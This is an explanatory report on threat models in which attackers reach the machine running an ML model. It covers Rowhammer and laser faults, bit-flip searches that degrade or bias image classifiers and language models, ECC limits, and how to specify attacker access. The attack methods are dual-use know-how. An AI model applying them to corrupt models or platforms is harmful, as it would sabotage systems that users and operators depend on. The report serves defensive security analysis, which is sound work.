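# Machine learning threat models in which the attacker can reach the computing platform

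## What changes when the attacker reaches the machine

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defenses against those attacks. Most work in the field concerns an attacker who can change a model's training data or the inputs it receives in use. A smaller literature concerns an attacker who can reach the computer that runs the model and read or alter its memory, programs and results. A model that withstands manipulated inputs may still have no protection against an attacker who can alter the machine.

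### The parts of a deployed model

Mathematically, a trained model is a function. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) write it as h_θ(x) in their computer security survey, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions match the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and using the model means computing h_θ(x) for new inputs.

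A computer needs more than θ to do this. The weights sit in a file, and a program has to load them into memory. The program also specifies the order of operations: multiply the inputs by the weights, add, apply a nonlinear function, and pass the result to the next layer. Developers usually write the program in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which uses numerical libraries for the computationally intensive arithmetic. A compiler and drivers turn that arithmetic into instructions for a particular processor. Serving software accepts a user's request, passes it to the model and sends back an answer. The platform is everything used to execute the model: processors, memory, drivers, libraries, compiler, serving software and the files they load.

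Hardly anyone builds the whole machine learning stack alone. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes a drone maker who takes a model academics posted online, ports it to another framework and runs it on a commercial cloud. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude, names eight parties to a machine learning pipeline, including separate providers for the data, the code, the model and the final service. Each party controls part of what determines the system's output.

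### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a security claim is meaningful only relative to a threat model.

The attacker's goal usually falls under one of three headings long used in computer security. Confidentiality here means keeping the weights or the training data secret. Integrity means that the model produces the outputs it should, so an attacker who gets a wrong answer of their choosing has broken it. Availability means that legitimate users can get a usable answer at all. The US standards institute's report on terminology for attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) uses "privacy" instead of the traditional security term "confidentiality".

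A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box attacker knows about the model's internals, though definitions differ on how much. NIST uses "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, and "gray-box" for the cases in between. Papernot and colleagues apply "white-box" to any attacker with some information about the model or its data. Two papers that both report "white-box robustness" may therefore have tested against attackers with quite different knowledge.

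Knowing the weights also differs from being able to change them. The standard white-box attacker reads θ to design a better input, without changing θ. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these two abilities in attackers who corrupt a model in memory. One attacker in the study knows the model but cannot control where the corruption occurs, and gains almost nothing from the knowledge.

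### Evasion, poisoning and the platform case

In an evasion attack the model is fixed and the attacker looks for a small change to the input. Write f for the model and x for an input that f classifies correctly. The attacker wants a change d such that

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) is wrong,

where ‖d‖ measures the size of the change and e is the bound on it. The measure can be ordinary Euclidean length, or the largest change to any one pixel, or the number of pixels changed. The attacks can be cheap. Papernot and colleagues report on the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input feature by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. A model with close to the best accuracy of its day on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images that the method produced.

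In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, and ordinary training carries those changes into the weights. A theoretical result by Kearns and Li, restated by Papernot and colleagues, shows that for any learner to keep its error rate at or below ε, the attacker's share of the training data must not exceed ε/(1+ε). For 90% accuracy, that limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. Attackers usually create one by poisoning, which means adding examples that contain the trigger to the training set. They later present the trigger to the finished model, so the attack requires control over both training data and inputs, as NIST notes. An attacker who controls the source code of the training program can also plant a backdoor.

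In the platform case the input is clean and so is the training data. The owner trained a good model, a user sends an honest photograph, and the answer comes out wrong because something between the two has changed. There are three places for the change:

- The weights. The machine computes the right function with the wrong numbers, for instance after a bit flip (a stored 0 becoming 1, or the reverse) in memory.
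- The program. The numbers are right but the machine does something else with them. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, made a microcontroller skip single instructions. Depending on the code they hit, a neuron then returned 0 whatever its input, or −y where it should have returned y.
- The reported output. The model computes the correct class and the software around it passes on another.

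The same access can serve any of the three goals. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic faults in small devices, lists misclassification, planting a backdoor after deployment, and recovering a model's secret parameters through controlled bit flips. It also mentions denial of service, but notes that an attacker close enough to inject faults can usually just cut the power.

### A correct guarantee for the wrong function

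For some models, one can prove that no evasion attack within the bound exists. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines this to mean that every input within distance e of x gets the same label as x. A program that proves such statements is a verifier, and it is sound if everything it proves is true.

A linear classifier with two inputs gives a simple example. Suppose its weights are (3, 4), so it computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the input (1, 1), the score is 7 and "yes" is correct. Changing the input by d changes the score by 3d₁ + 4d₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that change is at most the length of the weight vector, √(9 + 16) = 5, times the length of d. To lower the score from 7 to 0, the attacker therefore needs an input change of length at least 7/5 = 1.4. This proves that no smaller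 change to the input can change the answer.

Now suppose the attacker changes the second weight from 4 to −4. In the usual 32-bit number format one bit holds the sign, so this takes a single bit flip. The machine then computes 3 − 4 = −1 and answers "no", even though the input change has length zero. The proof is still correct for the function with weights (3, 4), but the machine is now running the function with weights (3, −4).

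The same arithmetic covers the other two places where a change can occur:

| What the attacker changed | What the machine computes | Result for (1, 1) | Input change needed to alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3x₁ + 4x₂ | 7, "yes" | 1.4 |
| Sign of the second weight | 3x₁ − 4x₂ | −1, "no" | 0.2 |
| Program skips the second product | 3x₁ | 3, "yes" | 1.0 |
| Serving software reverses the answer | −(3x₁ + 4x₂) | −7, "no" | 1.4 |

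The skipped product is the nastiest of these, to my mind's eye of any tester, because the answer to (1, 1) is still right.

The model would still pass a test on clean inputs, but the guaranteed distance has shrunk from 1.4 to 1.0. The change (−1.1, 0), which has length 1.1, now changes the answer to "no", although the proof for the original weights rules that out.

Attacks on the machine differ from poisoning in their timing. A verifier that checks a poisoned model at least examines the weights the machine will use. If the attacker makes a change after the check, or in a part of the machine that the verifier doesn't model, the machine runs a different function from the one that was verified. The guarantee still holds in full against an attacker who can only send inputs.

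The two functions differ a little even when nobody has tampered with the machine. Proofs usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, the result is 0 if the machine works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Processors that run many operations in parallel may not always use the same order. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used numerical error to defeat verifiers' guarantees. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

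That attacker has to meet the demanding requirements of supplying the network and knowing a good deal about where it will run, but needs no access to the machine while it is running. Szász and colleagues conclude that a proof should cover the deployment environment as well as the model. Such a proof would account for rounding, but not for an attacker who can alter the environment after the proof is finished, because it would describe the environment as it was before the change.

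### Two research traditions

Research on manipulated inputs and data began in learning theory and spam filtering. NIST traces it to Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient methods efficiently produce adversarial inputs for neural networks and other models, and research then grew quickly. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

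This tradition assumed that the machine computes correctly. Papernot and colleagues write that attacks at run time "do not tamper with the targeted model". They explicitly leave out trusted computing platforms, meaning hardware and software designed to protect a computation from interference, and they treat access to the system that hosts a model during training as an ordinary access-control problem. The first version of the survey, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), already made this exclusion. It seems to reflect limited space more than a judgement that the threat is unreal, because they give it as an example of work they could not fit in, and their description of the attack surface includes corrupting the model and tampering with its outputs.

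Nine years later, NIST makes much the same distinction and leaves attacks on deployment platforms to traditional cybersecurity. The distinction is not a strict one, because the six attacker capabilities in NIST's taxonomy include control of the model's parameters and control of source code, including third-party libraries. The taxonomy therefore covers a doctored library but presumably not a fault in the server's memory.

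Hardware security researchers had long used faults to attack cryptographic devices before they applied the same tools to neural networks. Breier and colleagues explain that disturbing a chip during encryption can reveal the secret key after a few attempts, and that skipping one comparison on a smartcard can let in someone with the wrong PIN. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) credits Liu and colleagues with the first fault attack on a neural network. Khalid, Hanif and Shafique date that attack to 2017 in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Liu and colleagues had two methods. One raises a single number in the output layer until the network outputs the attacker's chosen class. The other searches for a set of changes that leaves the results for most other inputs unchanged.

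That work was a software simulation. Breier and colleagues then presented what they believed was the first physical attack. They opened the package of a cheap 8-bit microcontroller and fired a laser at the chip while it ran a small network with random weights. They caused misclassifications with three of the four functions they targeted. With the fourth, softmax, which normally produces the final class probabilities, the device returned nothing or invalid values. They tested handwritten digits only in simulation, based on the faults they had seen, and success rates above 50% required faults in at least half the neurons of the last hidden layer. The experiment shows that a physical fault can change what a network computes, but it is weak evidence about a server in a data centre, since the researchers had the chip on a bench and the device itself signalled when to fire. *An Overview of Laser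 Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) still found that several of the attacks it surveyed existed only in simulation.

The assumptions here are nearly the reverse of those in the work on inputs. The attacker leaves the input unaltered and either has the device in hand or can disturb it some other way. Breier and colleagues set aside faults in the input layer because it would be easier to alter the input directly, but Khalid and colleagues argue that inputs are often hard to manipulate in practice, while sensors and processors in public places are easy to reach. Whether the input or the hardware is easier to reach surely depends on whether the system is, say, a camera on a pole or a model behind a web interface.

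Hong and colleagues applied the hardware attacker model to the cloud. Their attacker never touches the device, but is a co-tenant, another customer whose programs run on the same physical machine. The attacker uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory through repeated memory accesses. Hong and colleagues also criticised earlier reliability studies for measuring how networks cope with random errors, because an attacker looks for the worst error available.

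Hardware security and adversarial learning still use some terms differently. *The Weight of a Bit* classes misclassification caused by a hardware fault as "evasion", a term from adversarial learning, even though the input never changes. This report uses "evasion" only for attacks that change the input. The two fields' threat models are merging faster than their vocabularies. *Cascade* (2026), which studies systems built from several AI components, assumes an attacker who uses the public interface like any customer and also runs programs on the same hardware as the target, without administrator rights or physical access. It assumes that side channels (leaks through timing, memory traffic and the like) and Rowhammer are feasible for this attacker, because customers isolated by software still share caches and memory modules.

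## Writing down the attacker's access

"Access to the machine" can mean a customer's ability to time a shared cache or an administrator's ability to replace every file on the disk. A defence that stops the customer may not stop the administrator. A threat model therefore has to describe access in enough detail for a reader to tell which attackers the security claim covers. The writer needs to list what needs protecting, work out which parties can reach it, and describe each party's access under six headings.

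### Assets and boundaries

The assets of a deployed model are its weights, users' prompts or other inputs, the outputs, the code that runs the model, and the availability of the service. For each asset except availability, the owner should decide whether it has to stay secret, stay correct, or both. For example, the weights of a publicly downloadable model aren't secret, but the owner still needs the machine to use the right ones.

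The next step is to record the boundaries between parties. A clinic might download a public model for sorting X-rays, train it a little further on its own images, and run it in the cloud on a rented GPU (graphics processing unit, the parallel processor that runs most large models). The weights go from a public repository to the clinic's disk, then to the cloud company's server, and then into the GPU's memory, which other customers may also be using. The framework and drivers also come from outside. Radiologists send images in and get answers back. At each crossing, the clinic should note who could read or change the asset on the other side. A checksum on the downloaded file protects the first crossing, but it won't detect a bit that flips later in the GPU's memory.

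### Who stands where

Six positions cover most of the parties on such a map:

- **Remote user.** This attacker sends requests and sees the answers, and perhaps how long they take. Most work on evasion attacks assumes this position.
- **Co-tenant.** This attacker has an ordinary customer's privileges on the machine that runs the model.
- **Cloud operator.** The company that runs the server can normally read or replace anything on it, unless special hardware prevents this.
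- **Insider.** An employee of the model's owner can do whatever their account allows. Someone who can upload a new weights file may have no way to touch the server's memory.
- **Supplier of software or chips.** A supplier acts before deployment and may have no access afterwards. An Oxford University report, GCSCC (2026), counts hardware and computing infrastructure as part of the AI supply chain, along with data flows and deployment environments.
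- **Holder of the device.** Someone with a camera or phone in their hands can probe the chip, disturb its power supply or, like Breier and colleagues, fire a laser at it.

If the owner allows an AI agent to run code on the platform, the agent's access needs to be described in the same way as any other party's.

Some attackers gain more access than their starting position gives them. For example, a co-tenant who becomes administrator of the server gains most of the cloud operator's powers. The threat model should specify whether it allows for this, because a defence against a few flipped bits is of little use against an attacker who can switch it off.

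### The six-part statement

Two attackers in the same position can differ a great deal, so a description of the attacker needs more than the position. The table below can be filled in for any attacker. Its last column shows what the clinic might write about a co-tenant, with invented figures.

| Part | What to write down | Example: co-tenant on the clinic's GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Observe, corrupt a few bits, replace a component, or control everything; and which asset this affects | Corrupt bits of the weights in GPU memory |
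| Precision | How closely the attacker can choose what changes | Can choose the memory page, but not the bit |
| Budget | How many changes, how much time or money, how many failed attempts | Ten flips; one week of rented GPU time |
| Persistence | How long a change lasts and what removes it | Until the server reloads the weights |
| Timing | When the attacker can act, relative to loading, checks and individual queries | Any time after loading; can't aim at one patient's image |
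| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the weights, the code, the memory layout and the defences | Has the public model but not the clinic's version; knows the defences |

The four operations are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger one doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a chip supplier who has replaced a component may never see any output. So an attacker who can perform two operations, such as reading the weights and flipping bits in them, needs an entry for each.

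When the attacker can act matters because the defender may check the system only at intervals. If the clinic compares the weights in memory with a trusted copy every hour, an attacker who can change the weights just after a check can cause wrong answers for nearly an hour before the next check.

Platform conditions should go on a separate line under the table. The most important one for bit flips is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair some errors and detect others. An administrator may be able to turn ECC on or off without changing the model, so any claim that depends on it should include that condition.

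### Four published attackers

Published threat models vary in how many of these entries they fill in. Hong and colleagues studied how much damage a single flipped bit can do to an image classifier. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence in which a small network checks the answers of a larger one. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. Its follow-up, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), produced far more bit flips, including some that ECC could not correct.

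The entries below come mainly from the papers' threat-model sections. The limit of 300 attempts and the last *GPUThor* entry come from the experiments. "Not stated" means the threat-model section doesn't give the information.

| | Hong and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *GPUHammer* | *GPUThor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Co-tenant on the same host machine | Not stated | Co-tenant on a time-shared GPU, with data in the same memory bank as the victim's | Co-tenant on a time-shared GPU, or an ordinary process on an unshared machine |
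| Operation | Flip bits of the model in main memory | Flip bits in weights, intermediate values or processing elements | Flip bits in the victim's data in GPU memory | Flip bits in the victim's data, or in GPU page tables to become administrator |
| Precision | Chosen location ("surgical") or none ("blind") | Exact (strong attacker) or random (weak attacker) | Finds weak rows, then steers the victim's data onto them | Works out the memory layout, then hammers the neighbours of chosen rows |
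| Budget | One flip in the main analysis; up to 300 attempts in the blind test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Persistence | Not stated | The same fault does not recur in consecutive runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Timing | While the model is in memory, serving requests | While the model computes an answer | While sharing the GPU, after finding weak rows | While sharing the GPU or running on it |
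| Knowledge of the model | None, or at least partial | Full, including where values sit in memory | Not stated | Not stated |
| ECC | Not stated | Not stated | Off | Tested off and on |

Both GPU papers make the modest assumption that the attacker runs code on the GPU with an ordinary user's privileges. Shared memory is a harder requirement to meet. Hong and colleagues' attack needs only a shared host, but *GPUHammer* requires the two customers' data to be in the same bank, a subdivision of a memory chip. Lin and colleagues argue that this can happen when a cloud service lets customers take turns on one GPU or divides a GPU finely among many small jobs. If the clinic rents a whole GPU, that attacker cannot carry out the attack. The second setting in *GPUThor* may still apply, since it needs only an unprivileged process on a machine that nobody else shares, such as one of the clinic's own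 programs after it has been compromised.

In *DeepDyve*, Li and colleagues don't say where the attacker is. They list Rowhammer and glitches in a chip's clock signal or supply voltage as possible sources of faults. Glitching usually requires someone near the device, while a co-tenant can carry out Rowhammer remotely. The threat model therefore covers at least two attacker positions that differ considerably in difficulty, and readers have to work out which one fits a given deployment.

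The entries can also depend on each other. The surgical attacker of Hong and colleagues places the victim's data in a weak spot in memory by using deduplication, a feature that merges identical memory pages belonging to different customers. This version of the attack is precise only if the host has deduplication turned on and the attacker already knows part of the model's contents. An owner who keeps the weights secret and whose provider has turned deduplication off faces a weaker attacker, although Hong and colleagues mention deduplication as just one way to place the data.

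### What happens when one assumption changes

Each power that researchers grant their attacker narrows an attack result, because the attack is then shown to work only for attackers who have that power. Granting the same power broadens a defence result, because a defence that stops a stronger attacker also stops weaker ones. The full knowledge that Li and colleagues give their attacker therefore makes *DeepDyve* a stronger defence paper, but the same assumption would make *GPUHammer* a weaker attack paper. This reasoning doesn't apply when neither attacker is simply stronger. For instance, an attacker with a single flip at a chosen location and one with a thousand random flips need separate tests.

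On the attack side, for example, Lin and colleagues state in *GPUHammer* that they assume ECC is off and leave the other case to future work. They justify the assumption by noting that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers disable ECC, since ECC can slow the GPU and take up some of its memory. The paper therefore shows that a co-tenant can ruin a model's accuracy on that type of GPU when ECC is off. It does not show whether turning ECC on, which NVIDIA recommends as the main defence, solves the problem.

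That conclusion depended on the attacker's budget as well. According to analyses that Lin and colleagues cite in *GPUThor*, ECC on these GPUs protects memory in blocks of 16 bytes. It corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but with three or more it may "correct" the data to a wrong value. The attacker therefore needs several flips in the same block. If n flips land at random among W blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about

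n² / 2W,

so doubling the number of flips quadruples the number of pairs. On the same model of GPU, *GPUThor* reports about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as *GPUHammer*. By this formula, that would mean roughly 50 million times as many pairs. Real flips don't land quite at random, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why a defence that was adequate against a handful of flips can fail against many thousands.

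With ECC on, Lin and colleagues could still crash the GPU and, in some cases, gain administrator rights. The attacker's position and starting privileges were almost the same as in the earlier paper. They enabled ECC on only one of their four types of GPU, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three didn't offer the option. Since some customers can turn ECC off and others have no way to enable it, the owner of a model has to find out which applies.

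*DeepDyve* shows the same thing for a defence. When the small network disagrees with the large one, the large one runs again, and the system accepts the second answer whatever it is. This works if the fault is gone by then. Li and colleagues assume it is, and argue that an attacker couldn't repeat the fault in time, since one published Rowhammer attack took several minutes to prepare.

But the attacker may not need to repeat anything. If the flipped bit belongs to a weight in main memory, it stays flipped until something overwrites it, and the memory chip's regular refreshes preserve the wrong value. The second run then reads the same wrong weight and gives the same wrong answer, which the system accepts. The assumption is reasonable for a brief fault in a calculation, but much less so for the co-tenant attacker described by Hong and colleagues, who targets a model that stays unchanged in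 memory while it serves requests. Reloading the weights from a trusted copy before the second run would make the assumption more realistic, but it would also slow recovery.

What the attacker knows about the model can change what the owner has to watch for. Hong and colleagues explain that a surgical attacker who doesn't know the model can only hope that accuracy falls. An attacker who knows the model can choose how far accuracy falls, or make the model misclassify one particular input while leaving overall accuracy almost intact. If the clinic runs test images every morning, it would probably notice the first attacker, but the second could change one patient's result without affecting the test.

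### What NIST and MITRE cover

Two public frameworks already classify attacks on AI, so nobody has to write a threat model from scratch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive models: control of training data, of the model, of test inputs and of source code, access to queries, and a limit on whether the attacker can set training labels. Its four-entry list for generative models adds control of resources, such as web pages that the model will read, and has no entry for source code, although the taxonomy discusses software dependencies under supply chains.

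Vassilev and colleagues define "model control" in terms of attacks other than bit flips. For predictive models, they describe an attacker who inserts a hidden trigger into the model or sends malicious updates while many parties train a model together. For generative models, their examples are public fine-tuning services and openly available weights. A co-tenant who can change three bits for ten minutes would have "model control" only by a generous reading, and using the term would hide the ways this attacker is weaker than someone who can retrain the whole model.

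The taxonomy's section on model extraction, which means stealing a model's weights or architecture, mentions two hardware attacks. One study recovered simple networks from electromagnetic signals, and another used Rowhammer to extract larger ones. But Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction as something an attacker does by submitting queries, while the first attack requires equipment near the device and the second requires a program on the same machine. A threat model that copied "query access" from the taxonomy would therefore omit the access these two attacks need.

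MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) instead catalogues how attackers behave against AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit, also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the same kind for ordinary computer networks. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, and 14 of its 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. These include initial access, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges and moving from one system to another, which makes ATLAS more useful than the previous source for describing how someone reaches the platform. It also rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps an owner decide what to worry about first.

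ATLAS also covers suppliers. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, which gives the definition of one ATLAS technique, lists hardware, data, the software stack and the model as parts an attacker might compromise. It adds that the attacker sometimes needs a second kind of access to complete the attack. For instance, a chip with a hidden trigger is harmless until somebody can supply the trigger.

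ATLAS is less useful for describing what the attacker can do after gaining access. Its "AI Model Access" tactic ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the system collects its data, so it groups an attacker who knows the weights with one who can stand in front of the camera. None of the 16 tactic descriptions specifies how many bits an attacker can change, or how precisely. MITRE also uses "persistence" to mean that an attacker keeps a foothold through restarts and changed passwords, while in the table above it means how long a change lasts. A flipped bit that disappears when the server restarts wouldn't count as persistence in ATLAS, even if the server ran for a month before restarting.

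Both organisations expect readers to use ordinary security guidance as well. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call traditional cybersecurity models essential but say that they miss some attack paths peculiar to AI. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to combine defences from adversarial machine learning with good practice for secure software, and they leave open whether some problems fall outside both fields. A bit flip in the weights nearly falls outside both. The clinic can follow ordinary guidance to isolate its server and turn on ECC, but it can't use that guidance to work out which weights matter or how wrong the answers could get. A threat model for the platform can use ATLAS to describe how the attacker gets in and the six-part table to describe what the attacker can do there.

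### Common mistakes

The term "white-box" is probably the most common source of confusion, because a reader of a paper about bit flips may think it means the attacker can change the weights as well as read them. It is safer to replace the label with two separate statements, "can read all the weights" and "can change up to k bits of them".

"Co-located" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean sharing a building, server, GPU or memory bank. Writers should name the smallest unit that the attacker and victim must share for the attack to work.

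Papers also state important assumptions outside the threat-model section. Hong and colleagues mention their reliance on deduplication in their experiments, two sections after their threat model. *GPUHammer* says in a footnote which clouds let customers disable ECC. Anyone who copies only the threat-model section into a security review will miss both.

Finally, an empty entry doesn't mean the attacker lacks that power. The threat models in three of the four papers in the table set no explicit limit on the number of flips. If a reviewer fills that gap with "one" because one flip was enough in the demonstration, a defence that corrects single flips will look complete.

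## Estimating the damage from altered weights

In a threat model, a limit of ten bit flips means little without an estimate of the damage those flips could do. The damage depends on how the machine stores each weight, what the attacker wants, and how well the attacker can choose which bits to flip.

### How one bit changes a weight

Most models store weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary. The 16-bit format called FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. An ordinary value is

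± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024),

where E is the whole number in the exponent bits and F the one in the fraction bits. A weight near 0.05 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so E is 10, or 01010 in binary. If the leading exponent bit flips, E becomes 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹¹, about 3,276. One bit has multiplied it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Bits other than the leading exponent bit matter much less. For a weight of 0.05, flipping the sign bit gives −0.05, and flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.00003. The leading exponent bit is 0 for any weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it can only raise the exponent.

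Many large language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits, the same number as the older 32-bit format (FP32). Flipping the leading exponent bit multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹²⁸. A weight between 1 and 2 instead becomes infinity or "not a number", a code for an undefined result, and either can stop the program with an error.

Developers often compress a trained model by storing its weights as small integers, a process called quantization. In the 8-bit version (INT8), the computer stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a step that many weights share. With a step of 0.001, the weight 0.05 is stored as 50, or 00110010 in binary. The leading bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the integer to 50 − 128 = −78 and the weight to −0.078.

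| Format | Layout | 0.05 after the largest single-bit change |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction bits | about 3,276 |
| BF16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 fraction bits | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 fraction bits | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| INT8 with step 0.001 | 8-bit integer | −0.078 |

A bit flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. Software usually picks the step so that the largest weight in the group lands near 127, so 128 steps is about the size of that weight. Suppose the weight multiplies an input of 1 and the layer's sum is normally around 2. The FP16 flip adds 3,276 to the sum, far more than everything else in it, while the INT8 flip subtracts 0.128.

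An owner worried about accidental or badly aimed bit flips therefore has good reason to prefer 8-bit integers, but the protection is incomplete. The quantization step is usually stored as a floating-point number, and a flip in its leading exponent bit would rescale every weight that shares it. Quantized models also tend to keep some small components in floating point.

Testing a model by flipping the leading bit of its weights, a rule used for INT8, can make a model in a four-bit format look robust when it isn't. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) attacked language models in FP4, a format in which software looks up each 4-bit code in a table of values. The leading bit of the code holds the sign, so flipping it changes nothing when the weight is 0. Flipping the leading bit in 500 weights had no noticeable effect on a Llama model with eight billion weights. When Xu and colleagues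 instead picked the bit that changed each weight's value most, 40 flips badly damaged the same model.

### Why most random flips do nothing

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They tried every bit of every weight in eight small digit classifiers. A full test of the largest model would have taken about 942 days, so for the big networks they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the leading exponent bit. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits removed more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models, 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every model had at least one weight where a single flip removed more than 90% of the accuracy.

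Those figures seem to contradict an older belief that networks tolerate random errors. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. Most of the difference comes from counting weights in one case and bits in the other. In VGG16, a large image classifier, 42.1% of weights were vulnerable, but usually through only one of their 32 bits. Flipping a random bit therefore has about a 42.1%/32 = 1.3% chance of doing serious damage.

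If flips land independently, the chance that at least one of n does damage is

1 − (1 − 0.013)ⁿ,

which passes one half at a little over 50 flips. "Random flips are harmless" is thus a claim about a few flips. At the VGG16 rate, 2,600 random flips would include about 34 damaging ones, so the network in the older study presumably had a more forgiving number format or suffered a milder kind of error.

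Network design also limits some errors. Many networks pass each sum through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a hugely negative sum caused by a bit flip isn't passed on. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one digit classifier with a variant that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

Researchers simulated attacks on VGG16 by an attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip, using published measurements of bit flips in 12 memory setups. They ran 25 simulations per setup, each with up to 300 attempts. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs damaged the model, ranging from 24 with the most vulnerable memory to one with the least. Only six of the 300 runs in total crashed the program. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can therefore still usually damage it if the memory is vulnerable enough.

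Language models seem to tolerate random flips at least as well, though the evidence is thinner. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, tried to make a Llama model with three billion weights favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi. They counted a prompt as a success if the sentiment of the answer shifted by more than a set amount. The unaltered model scored 12.5% through ordinary variation. Twelve random flips raised the score to 19.3%, and twelve chosen flips raised it to 85.0%.

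Yan and colleagues also offer a proof that few bits are worth flipping, but they assume that, to a first approximation, only a small set of weights affects the attacker's objective. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the comparison with random flips is better evidence.

### Finding the bits that matter

Attackers look for the right bits with the same tool that developers use for training. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on a set of examples, and its gradient with respect to a weight gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a small change Δw in a weight with gradient g,

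change in loss ≈ g × Δw.

The INT8 flip above changes a weight by 0.128. If the loss gradient for that weight is 0.001, the loss barely changes, but if the gradient is 20, the loss changes by about 2.6, which is a lot for most models. A typical network has many weights with small gradients and few with large ones, so a random flip usually has little effect on the loss.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and a bit flip is often a large one. Attackers therefore use gradients to shortlist candidate flips, then try each one on their own copy of the model. The Bit-Flip Attack that Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019 set this pattern for image classifiers. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the search as finding the most damaging flip in each layer, keeping the worst of these, and repeating the process on the altered model. The attacker needs the weights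 and some sample data, and does all of this offline. Attacks of this type can push an image classifier towards random guessing with tens of flips among millions of weights.

Estimating damage one bit flip at a time is a compromise, because it misses interactions between flips. But nobody can test every combination, since a model with eight billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits and about 2 × 10²¹ pairs of bits. Xu and colleagues showed that the interactions can matter. They badly damaged one model with two rounds of ten flips, but couldn't do it by choosing 20, or even 50, in a single round. The first ten flips change the gradients, so a list made beforehand is out of date.

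Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to damage a language model to one. They scored each weight by its gradient multiplied by the largest change that a single flip could make. To keep the altered weight looking normal and the program running, they ruled out any flip that would take the weight outside the range already present in its layer. For example, if a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the rule allows changing 0.5 to −0.5 but not to 32,768.

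They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In BF16, one bit flip reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so 0% suggests that the models had stopped giving answers in a usable form. For the 14-billion-weight model, the search took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

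This result weakens the case for integer formats as a defense against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. The flips in *SBFA* did their damage without producing enormous values, by staying within limits much like those INT8 imposes. When Guo and colleagues could alter only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough to make an INT8 model fail in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task. When they could also alter the components left in floating point, one flip was enough in all 14. They regard the second setting as more realistic because a deployed model contains both formats.

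Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable weights in an 8-bit version of one of their classifiers. That network had about 62,600 weights and classified handwritten digits, so the finding is weak evidence about language models.

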